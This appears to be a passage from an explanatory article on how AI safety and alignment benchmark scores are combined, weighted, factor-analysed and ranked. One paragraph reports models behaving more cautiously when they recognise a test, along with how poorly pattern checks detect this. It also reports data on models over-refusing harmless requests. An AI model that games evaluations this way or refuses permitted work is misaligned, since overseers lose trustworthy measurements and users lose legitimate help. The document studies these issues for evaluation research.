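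Once somebody supplies exchange rates between benchmarks, composite scores have Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules instead of Arrow's problem of none. Every set of positive rates gives a rule that ranks all models consistently, respects dominance and compares any two models without using other models' scores. The tester then has to justify one set of rates over the others.

### Counting the same failure over a declared mix of tasks

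The rates are easiest to justify when every benchmark counts the same kind of failure. Suppose a bank wants to know how often an assistant would reveal a customer's private data. Model J does so on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 4% of requests that contain a deliberate attack. Model K does so on 0.3% and 1%. The bank can weight and add each model's two results once it states what share of requests contain attacks.

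| Share of requests that are attacks | J: leaks per 100,000 requests | K: leaks per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 178 | 314 |
| 10% | 490 | 370 |
| 50% | 2,050 | 650 |

The last row averages the two benchmarks with equal weights, which assumes that half of all requests are attacks. If the true share is 2%, the results support the claim that J would leak data about 43% less often than K. This is a strong claim, because a count of leaks has a true zero and a unit that everyone understands.

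The average is unreliable if the mix of requests changes. K becomes the better choice once attacks exceed 6.25% of requests, and attackers who discover that J is vulnerable will probably attack more often. The test prompts also have to resemble real requests of each kind.

### Adding up expected harm

When failures differ in kind, a tester can multiply the frequency of each kind by a stated severity. Suppose a company expects to lose $100 each time a coding assistant deletes a file and $20,000 each time it leaks customer records. In 100,000 test tasks, model L deletes 400 files and leaks records once, while model M deletes 100 files and leaks records three times.

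| | Deleted files | Leaks | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 400 × $100 | 1 × $20,000 | $60,000 |
| M | 100 × $100 | 3 × $20,000 | $70,000 |

This supports the claim that, at the stated severities, L would cost the company about $10,000 less than M per 100,000 tasks like these. Someone who disagrees with a severity can change it and recalculate. For example, M is cheaper if a leak costs less than $15,000.

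Severe failures are usually the rarest and the hardest to weigh against other failures, so the most important part of the total is also the least certain. Even if L and M were equally likely to leak records, four leaks would split 3 to 1 or more unevenly 62.5% of the time. So the ranking of L and M could easily be due to luck, although the difference between 400 deletions and 100 almost certainly isn't.

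### Choosing exchange rates openly

Preference ratings and rubric grades don't count failures, so someone entitled to decide must set exchange rates for them. Suppose the company buying A, B or C decides that one percentage point of safety is worth 20 rating points or 0.2 of a rubric grade. Dividing the ratings by 20 and the grades by 0.2 converts both to percentage points of safety.

| Model | Safety | Preference | Rubric | Total |
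|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 70 | 35 | 201 |
| B | 90 | 72 | 37 | 199 |
| C | 80 | 65 | 40 | 185 |

This supports the claim that, for this buyer, A is better than B by the equivalent of two percentage points of safety. The claim still holds if the units change, because the exchange rates change with them. If the leaderboard doubled all its ratings, one percentage point of safety would be worth 40 rating points instead of 20, and A would still lead by the equivalent of two percentage points. Only differences between totals are meaningful, because the zero of the preference rating is arbitrary.

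The result applies only to people who accept the rates. If a percentage point of safety were worth 0.1 of a grade instead of 0.2, A and B would tie. Constant rates may also be unrealistic, because a buyer may care more about a rise in the pass rate from 80% to 81% than about one from 98% to 99%, or the reverse. A developer who chooses the rates after seeing the results can often pick the winner.

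A company's choice of model gives some evidence of how it trades one benchmark score against another, even if it never states an exchange rate. Börgers and Choo treat a planner's choices as evidence of how the planner weighs one person's interests against another's, and the same reasoning applies to buyers.

### Failures that no gain should offset

With any of these methods, a large enough gain can make up for any failure. Many people would reject this for the most severe failures, because no number of well-written emails seems to compensate for a working recipe for a nerve agent. Rules that don't allow such trades are called non-compensatory.

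The simplest is a threshold, which excludes every model that falls below a stated minimum on one component. The tester then ranks the remaining models in some other way. A minimum pass rate of 85% excludes C, however high its rubric grade, and a minimum of 92% also excludes B. OpenAI's blocking evaluation is a threshold on internal use. A threshold doesn't require comparable units or levels, since it applies to one component at a time. But it treats nearly identical models very differently. On a test with 500 prompts, a pass rate near 92% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a model scoring 91.9% and one scoring 92.1% could easily fall on opposite sides of the minimum by chance.

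Ranking models by their worst component also prevents high scores from hiding a low one, but it does need comparable levels, so somebody has to decide which rubric grade is as bad as which pass rate. With the fixed anchors from the section on rescaling, the worst normalized score is 0.667 for A, 0.711 for B and 0.625 for C, so B comes first. If the tester considers 85% the lowest tolerable pass rate and uses it as the lower safety anchor instead of 0%, B's worst score drops to 0.333 and A comes first.

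It seems more reasonable to let gains in helpfulness offset an increase in severe failures only below a stated failure rate than to never allow it. The stricter rule is hard to defend because every useful model has some chance of failing severely. A company that followed it would have to prefer a nearly useless model with 1.0 severe failures per billion requests to an excellent one with 1.1, and would probably end up with a model that refuses everything.

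Testers would then have to show that a model is below the limit, which is difficult when the limit is low. If the limit is one severe failure per million requests, they need about three million representative requests with no severe failures to be 95% confident that the model meets it. Finding no severe failures on 1,000 prompts rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Testers would find severe failures sooner with prompts designed to provoke them, but couldn't tell from the results how common those failures are in ordinary use.

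## Whether alignment benchmarks measure one thing

How much a gain on one component offsets a loss on another would matter much less if all the components measured the same trait. Suppose a single property, alignment, made models do well on safety tests, preference votes and rubrics alike. Each score would then be a noisy measurement of it, and averaging would reduce the noise instead of trading one good quality for another. Researchers can test this defense of composites by checking whether models that do well on one alignment benchmark usually do well on the others.

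### Thermometers and price indexes

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* uses a set of mediocre thermometers to explain what psychologists call a reflective measure. The temperature causes all the readings and each thermometer adds its own error, so the average is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. An economic index is a formative measure, meaning its components define it. For example, a price index summarizes the prices of bread and rent but does not cause them.

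The two kinds of measure need different treatment. If one thermometer disagrees with nine others, we suspect that it is faulty, but nobody treats rent as a faulty reading of inflation when it rises while other prices fall. Removing one thermometer makes the temperature measurement a little less precise, whereas removing rent from a price index changes what the index measures. The builder of an index therefore has to justify every component and weight.

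The simplest reflective model has one factor. If *y<sub>mi</sub>* is model *m*'s score on component *i*, measured from the average model, then

$$y_{mi} = \lambda_i \theta_m + \varepsilon_{mi}$$

Here *θ<sub>m</sub>* is the model's level of the trait, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the component's loading (how strongly the trait affects it), and *ε<sub>mi</sub>* is the error, meaning everything else that affects the score. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, averaging *n* components divides that variance by *n*. If we rescale every component to a variance of 1 and each has a loading of 0.7, the trait explains 49% of the variance in one component, 79% in an average of four and 94% in an average of sixteen.

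Averaging does not cancel errors that several benchmarks share. Stanford AIMS Lab represents these errors as a second common cause of the scores, such as sensitivity to prompt formatting. If one judge grades every benchmark and scores long answers higher, that bias affects an average over forty benchmarks as much as an average over four.

### From responses to a trait

Item response theory, which came out of educational testing, applies the same idea to individual test items. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model *m* passes item *j* is

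$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

The difficulty *b<sub>j</sub>* is the trait level at which a model passes the item half the time, and the discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>* is how sharply the probability of passing rises around that level. For an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, models at trait levels 0, 1 and 2 pass 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. If every item has the same discrimination, this is the simplest Rasch model, which is related to the one described earlier for judges.

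The formula uses only the product of *a<sub>j</sub>* and the difference between *θ<sub>m</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>*. The predictions therefore stay the same if we add 100 to every trait level and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every discrimination. Data can't determine the zero or the unit, so the trait is an interval scale at best. Even the equal spacing depends on the assumed curve, because stretching the top of the trait scale and changing the curve to match would give the same predictions.

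A plain pass rate ranks models exactly as the estimated trait does if every model answers the same items and all items have the same discrimination. When discriminations differ, the best estimate gives more weight to items with higher discrimination, but the pass rate is still a good approximation if the discriminations are similar. The pass rate is less reliable for measuring how far apart models are on the trait, since a gain of one trait unit adds 23 percentage points in the example above and the next unit adds 15. The approximation fails if models with more of the trait are less likely to pass some items, because the average still counts those passes in a model's favor.

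### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test so far of the idea that safety benchmarks measure one trait. It uses responses from 192 chat models to 5,067 items from eight benchmarks, excluding unanswered items and those on which every model got the same result.

| Benchmark | What earns a point | Scoring method | Items | Factor |
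|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Model judge | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing a harmful request | Fine-tuned model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing a harmful request | Model judge | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | Model judge | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity score | 817 | Truthfulness |
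| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | Text matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Text matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to find how few underlying traits could reproduce the correlations between the eight estimates.

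One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that researchers usually want below 0.06, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, but their CFI, a measure of fit, was 0.88, below the usual minimum of 0.95. Three factors explained 77% and had a CFI of 0.97.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked models very similarly (correlation 0.89), and both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness, so a model's strictness is almost no help in predicting its truthfulness.

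Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models to the individual items. In the model with only one trait, the average loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. So the single trait that best describes these benchmarks is mostly readiness to refuse, which few people would call alignment.

The evidence that one factor is too few is stronger than the evidence for any particular number. Two factors did better than three on some of the statistical criteria, and even the three-factor solution missed the usual RMSEA standard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and describe the factor names as summaries, not established traits. The third factor looks the weakest because part of what AdvBench and Health-ORSC share could be the scoring method. They are the only two benchmarks scored by text matching.

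### One number from three factors

An equal-weight average of these eight benchmarks counts refusal strictness several times, because HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB measure much the same behavior. It also hides how many more harmless requests stricter models refuse. Suppose a developer makes a model refuse more often, and its scores rise by five percentage points on each of those three benchmarks, fall by 12 on OR-Bench-Hard and stay the same on the other four. The average rises by 0.4 points, although the model now refuses 12 more of every 100 harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard.

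Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested what happens when a composite's components conflict. In a composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation between components was −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests earned points, raised the average correlation to 0.78. After the reversal, 25 well-chosen items also reproduced the composite's ranking of models more closely, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.79 before.

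But the reversed composite measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything gets the highest score. A tester who wants models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones has to keep the original directions and accept that the average combines two competing goals. The average correlation among all eight benchmarks in their original directions was only 0.10, compared with 0.49 in the one-factor example above. A composite of them is therefore more like a price index, which combines different things, than an average of repeated measurements of one thing. It can still be legitimate if its builder can justify the weight given to each benchmark, but readers would learn more from the separate scores.

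A single benchmark can have the same problem. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited the refusal tests in HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks. Three of the four relevant datasets were saturated, with mean pass rates between 92% and 94%, so only HarmBench still separated the 81 language models. Stewart and colleagues then compared how well statistical models of the responses predicted held-out results. The best model with a single trait had an error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

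The copyright items were the main reason a single trait did not fit the HarmBench requests well. Whether a model reproduces song lyrics probably depends on what it memorized as well as on its willingness to refuse. Using two traits instead of one for the remaining requests lowered the error only from 0.293 to 0.278. A HarmBench score that excludes the copyright items therefore comes fairly close to measuring one thing, at least for these models.

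The single score also distorted comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse, pass rates differed by developer on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each type of request, the difference remained on only one item. However, this matching could also have hidden real differences between the developers.

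### Capability benchmarks

The idea that benchmarks measure one trait fits tests of general ability better. In *benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. This sum, called the first component, explained about half the variance.

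That share is close to the 47% for the safety benchmarks, but the signs of the weights distinguish the two cases. Every capability benchmark listed for the component had a positive weight, so models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. A second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found a similar pattern when models work as agents. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools), and a single factor explained most of the variation in scores. After they selected 12 benchmarks, every other benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance, was among the benchmarks that added independent information. The eight models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a common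 factor is easier to find when abilities differ that much.

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a measure of this common factor, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of individual items. Because it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because ratios aren't meaningful on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius.

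Epoch AI's method would not work on the eight safety benchmarks without changes. Epoch AI assumes that higher capability raises the expected score on every benchmark, but no single trait could raise the scores on both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard when one falls as the other rises.

### Safetywashing

Even if several alignment benchmarks shared one strong factor, that factor might be general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this for the benchmarks of the time in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks. They then correlated these scores with the models' safety scores, arranged so that higher meant safer.

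| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preference | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
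| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. Someone who averaged ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench would find the high correlations that the thermometer argument predicts, but the average would mostly measure capability. The result also casts doubt on the truthfulness factor in the 2026 study, since TruthfulQA helps define it. But the two teams scored TruthfulQA differently, so the factor may depend less on capability than the 0.81 suggests.

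More recent tests find weaker and less consistent links. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests on about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the last two correlations became 0.34 and −0.16, though these changes were within the margin of error. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how prone models are to dangerous behavior when they act as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Arena rating.

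One reason for the difference is that many of the older benchmarks tested knowledge, while the newer ones test behavior. The scoring rule also affects how strongly benchmarks correlate. In R-Judge, models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that the headline score correlated at 0.76 with one of the knowledge tests, but the share of harmless records that a model labeled correctly correlated at only 0.16. The headline score is also a poor measure of judgment, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models.

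### Training, test awareness and the choice of models

Training can also create or remove a common factor. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 capability benchmarks before testing them. The average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and the first component then explained 86% of the variance. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in what developers trained their models on. Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with safety benchmarks.

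Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a common factor. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores, but under the second explanation, the scores would no longer be correlated if developers changed their priorities. Epoch AI sees a hint of this in its second component, on which Claude models score highest. Those models did well on agent tasks and relatively poorly on advanced mathematics.

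The same could happen with alignment. A developer that invests heavily in safety may train for refusals, honesty and resistance to manipulation together, which would make the three correlate even if they had nothing else in common. Wang and colleagues found that similarly capable models differed considerably in safety depending on who made them. If developer effort explains the correlation, a high score on one safety test would be evidence of the developer's general effort, but weaker evidence about a behavior the developer had neglected.

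Models that act more cautiously when they recognize a test could create another misleading factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were in an evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every HarmBench prompt, the median model's estimated trait rose by 1.69, on a scale that assumes a standard deviation of 1 across models. A check for unusual response patterns flagged only 35% of these runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing each run with the model's earlier estimate caught 84%, but this requires a result from before the change. If a model behaved this way on every safety benchmark, averaging its scores would not remove the error.

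Factors also depend on which models researchers include. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing harmless records on R-Judge and refusing or failing harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark. This apparent trade-off disappeared with 18 models, where the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model groups drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

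The factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues uses a much better sample of 134 models, but the negative correlation it found between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones may not hold for other models. As the first section described, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on both than its predecessor. If most developers achieved this, scores on the two kinds of benchmark could become positively correlated, and their average would come closer to measuring one trait.

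### Rare severe failures

A factor explains the ways models commonly differ, so it can miss a rare but severe failure. An item that every model passes provides no information about differences between models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting. If one model out of 134 gives a workable recipe for a nerve agent, that response barely affects the correlations. Like a pass rate, the two-parameter formula ignores severity.

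Shortening a test makes this worse. In the two-parameter model, the information that an item provides about a model's trait level is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2 \, P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P_j(\theta)\bigr)$$

An item that the model passes half the time is therefore about 250 times as informative as one with the same discrimination that it passes 99.9% of the time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this formula to choose items for each model and could estimate several benchmark scores from about ten items, which reduced the number of items needed by 97% to 99%. This is useful for tracking refusal strictness during training. But the procedure avoids prompts that a model almost always handles safely, and a tester would have to use those prompts to look for its rarest failures.

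## How often rankings change when the rule changes

If every component measured the same trait, most reasonable ways of combining the scores would rank models in nearly the same order. Alignment benchmarks seem to measure at least two traits, so the order may depend on the rule. Researchers can measure how much the order changes by keeping the component scores fixed and varying the normalization, the weights or the formula. They have mostly done this with capability benchmarks. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a suite that mixes refusal rates, preference ratings and rubric grades, although a few safety projects publish enough component scores to run one.

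### GLUE and SuperGLUE under other rules

Dehghani and colleagues argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that the choice of tasks alone can change which method looks best. Rofin and colleagues kept the tasks the same but changed the rule for combining scores. They re-ranked 30 entries on the language benchmark GLUE and 22 on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, including one human baseline on each. Both benchmarks normally rank entries by arithmetic mean. The table compares the new rankings with the original ones using Kendall's tau, which is −1 when the order is completely reversed.

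| Rule | GLUE: tau | GLUE: same winner | SuperGLUE: tau | SuperGLUE: same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | Yes | 0.45 | Yes |
| Borda count | 0.41 | Yes | 0.24 | Yes |
| Dowdall (1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on) | 0.28 | Yes | 0.12 | No |
| Copeland's rule | 0.23 | Yes | 0.08 | No |
| Plurality (most first places) | 0.03 | Yes | −0.15 | No |
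| Minimax (smallest worst defeat in majority votes) | −0.05 | Yes | −0.50 | Tied |

On SuperGLUE, three of the six rules ranked the human baseline first, and minimax tied it with the model that had the highest average. People did best on several individual tasks, and these rules give that more weight than an average does.

The correlations are a poor guide to how much the top of the ranking changes. On GLUE, the geometric mean gave the same top seven as the arithmetic mean, even though tau was only 0.56. Some of the lowest correlations also reflect ties, since minimax and plurality each left 17 SuperGLUE entries tied with others.

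Rofin and colleagues also looked for task weights that would let a given SuperGLUE entry beat every other entry in majority votes among the tasks. Such weights existed for 10 of the 22 entries. The language model T5, for example, wins if two of the tasks each get half the weight. Each of those 10 entrants could therefore have proposed weights that put it first, though others would not necessarily have accepted them.

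### A stable ranking of 13 models

The ranking hardly changes in a more recent benchmark, *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 800 financial tasks that require looking up data with software tools. A program computes three of its nine metrics, such as whether the model chose the right tools, and a judge model grades the other six from 1 to 5. The overall score is the mean of all nine, with the grades first divided by 5.

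Cao and colleagues tried twelve other ways to combine the same scores. They left out each metric in turn, gave equal weight to groups of metrics (with two different groupings), and replaced the mean with the median. Kendall's tau with the published ranking never fell below 0.974, and the top three were always Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Converting a grade of 1 to a score of 0 instead of 0.2 doesn't change the order, but it lowers the weakest model's score from 0.41 to 0.29.

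The rankings are stable partly because some models match or beat others on every metric. Opus 4.6 is at least as good as Sonnet 4.6 on all nine, so no choice of positive weights can rank Sonnet 4.6 higher.

The figure of 0.974 is easier to interpret as a number of swaps. If a new rule reverses *d* pairs among *n* models, and there are no ties,

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4d}{n(n-1)}$$

With 13 models there are 78 pairs, and reversing one pair gives a Kendall's tau of 1 − 2/78 = 0.974. In the regrouped rankings, only DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash swapped, in eighth and ninth place. But tau would also be 0.974 if the top two had swapped, because every pair counts equally. On a leaderboard of 100 models, the leader could fall to sixth place and tau would still be 0.998. A tester who reports a high correlation therefore also needs to report whether the winner changed.

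The winner in FinTrace changes if we rank models by their worst normalized metric, a rule the paper did not try. GPT-5.4 then comes first with 0.578, its score for using the information it retrieved (2.89/5). Both Claude models drop to 0.530, their score for factually correct final answers (2.65/5). GPT-5.4 also has the highest grade for correct answers, so a bank that cared mainly about correctness might reasonably prefer it. FinTrace tested only averages and medians of nearly the same metrics, so its results show that the ranking is robust only to that kind of change.

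### Safety scores under other graders and formulas

The broadest recent test of safety rankings changed how responses were graded rather than how scores were combined. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five benchmarks of harmful requests into their prompts and their scorers. A scorer is the judge model with its instructions and scale. They graded 13 open models' responses to every set of prompts with every scorer. Because they reused the same responses, changes between scorers could not come from a model answering differently.

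Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded one scorer that counted nearly every response as unsafe. Under every remaining combination, Gemma-2 placed among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop refusing placed among the four least safe. In the middle of the rankings, a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions, and two other specialized models moved across six. These benchmarks can therefore identify a model with its safeguards removed, but they are unreliable for choosing between two ordinary models with similar scores.

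Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a typical standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. This was true for eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. The benchmarks' rankings also agreed more on some types of harm than on others, with an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

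Changing the scoring method can reverse large gaps on capability tests too. On one cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and Gemma-4 scored 45.7% based on answers extracted from written replies, but Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% based on answer probabilities.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 methods for stopping the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing violent or sexual images. It scores each method on safety, adherence to the prompt, image quality, and robustness, which measures how well the safety survives further training on harmless images. It combines the four scores with the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A single low score pulls this mean down sharply. Because the component scores are published, they can also be combined in other ways.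 The table shows the paper's top six methods rescored under two other rules, with ranks among all 11 methods in brackets.

| Method | Safety | Prompt | Quality | Robustness | Harmonic mean (published) | Arithmetic mean | Worst component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.956 (1) | 0.956 (1) | 0.934 (1) |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.940 (2) | 0.941 (2) | 0.919 (2) |
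| ESD | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.684 | 0.866 (3) | 0.883 (3) | 0.684 (4=) |
| SPM | 0.920 | 0.980 | 0.946 | 0.684 | 0.865 (4) | 0.883 (4) | 0.684 (4=) |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.657 | 0.842 (5) | 0.863 (5) | 0.657 (6) |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.809 (6) | 0.823 (6) | 0.724 (3) |

Ranking by the arithmetic mean keeps the first seven methods in the same order. Ranking by the lowest component score keeps the top two in place but moves SalUn from sixth to third, because its lowest score is higher than those of ESD, SPM and MACE.

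Changing one component affected the rankings more than changing the mean did. When Alam and colleagues measured robustness after training on non-English prompts instead of general ones, ESD fell from third to seventh. When they used artistic and medical images, STEREO rose from seventh to third. RECE came first in all three settings.

EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* ranks 17 language models on criteria such as respect for human rights and avoiding socially harmful actions, using preliminary data from early 2026. For the top five models, the overall score is the arithmetic mean of three component scores. GPT-5.5, for example, scores (59 + 100 + 68)/3 = 75.7. The geometric mean of its component scores is the cube root of 59 × 100 × 68, or 73.8.

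| Model | Component scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Worst component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74, 100, 68 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71, 100, 66 | 79.0 | 77.7 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59, 100, 68 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60, 100, 64 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 57, 100, 64 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 57 |

These five models keep the same order under the geometric mean. Ranking them by their worst component swaps GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but only because of a one-point difference between rounded scores, which could easily be noise.

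### Missing results

All these comparisons assume that every model has a score on every component, but many models don't. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. It also notes that developers generally report results on a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of benchmarks.

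Suppose model A's developer never publishes its rubric grade. With the fixed anchors from the section on rescaling, A's normalized scores on safety and preference are 0.96 and 0.75. B's scores on all three components are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.711. There are several common ways to fill the gap:

| Treatment of A's missing grade | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average whatever scores each model has | 0.855 | 0.804 |
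| Use only the components both models have | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| Give A the average rubric score of B and C | 0.818 | 0.804 |
| Use A's true grade of 7.0 | 0.792 | 0.804 |

A ranks first under the first three treatments, but B would rank first if A's developer published the missing grade. A developer could therefore improve its model's rank by leaving out a weak result. It would be more informative to report that A leads only if its missing grade is above about 7.3, so that readers can judge how likely that is.

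Rules that use only rankings can skip missing comparisons instead of filling in scores. Rofin and colleagues deleted scores at random from GLUE and SuperGLUE, then replaced the missing scores with medians to compute the arithmetic mean. Copeland's rule recovered the original top seven better than the mean did. But skipping comparisons can also decide the winner. On the video benchmark VALUE, the human baseline wins under Copeland's rule and minimax with scores on only six of 11 tasks, which is no evidence of how people would do on the other five.

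Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, ranked models using Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry ratings from pairs to longer rankings. On several large capability leaderboards, these rankings still correlated strongly with rankings by average score when 95% of the measurements were missing. This is encouraging for testers who want to save money by running each model on a sample of items. It is much less reassuring when developers choose which results to publish, because the unpublished results are probably worse.

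A stricter policy is to make only the comparisons that the data cover. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined four agents on a set of web tasks. One agent, based on Llama 3.3, had no results for tasks that involve images, so Huang treated an overall comparison of all four as unsupported and compared them only on the three types of task they had in common. The order of the agents stayed the same, but the ranking applied only to those three types.

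### Noise and rank reversal

A ranking can also change by chance. If removing two votes makes two arena leaders swap places, collecting more votes would help to separate them. The reversal that model D caused earlier did not involve chance, so more testing would not have prevented it.

Both problems can affect the same pair of models. With fixed anchors and equal weights, B leads A by 0.0115. Suppose the safety test had 500 prompts, and the standard errors of the gaps in preference rating and rubric grade were 10 points and 0.1 of a grade. The standard error of the gap in pass rates is then about 1.6 percentage points. After rescaling and dividing by three, the components contribute standard errors of 0.0053, 0.0042 and 0.0037, which combine to

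$$\sqrt{0.0053^2 + 0.0042^2 + 0.0037^2} \approx 0.0077$$

B's lead under equal weights is about 1.5 standard errors, less than the usual threshold of roughly two. A larger test could show that the lead is real, but someone who gave more weight to safety could still rank A first.

Huang separates the two effects on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix real software bugs. It has 500 problems from 12 code repositories, and the public score weights each problem equally. Huang recomputed the scores of 134 submissions, weighting each repository equally instead. The largest change in a score was 12 percentage points, and a different submission came first. It had solved 78.8% of the problems, behind two submissions that tied at 79.2%, and its reweighted score was 78.0%. One of the former leaders fell to 76.8%.

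The 95% confidence intervals for the two reweighted scores overlap heavily, running from about 69% to 85% and from 69% to 83%, so the apparent rank reversal is uncertain. Among the 45 pairs in the original top ten, Huang found only five with a clear winner, meaning that the interval for the gap excluded zero and the gap was at least two points. For one more pair, the conclusion depended on the weighting. The other 39 were unresolved, and after a correction for making 45 comparisons, none of the 45 pairs had a clear winner. The top ten were therefore too close to rank under equal repository weights, and the data don't show that reweighting changes which submission is truly best.

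Some of the other changes of winner in this literature also involve near ties. On the web tasks, human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, judging that it succeeded 33.9% of the time and GPT-4o 32.8%. A GPT-4o-mini judge ranked GPT-4o first, but the gap was so narrow that a small bias in the judge was enough to reverse the order.

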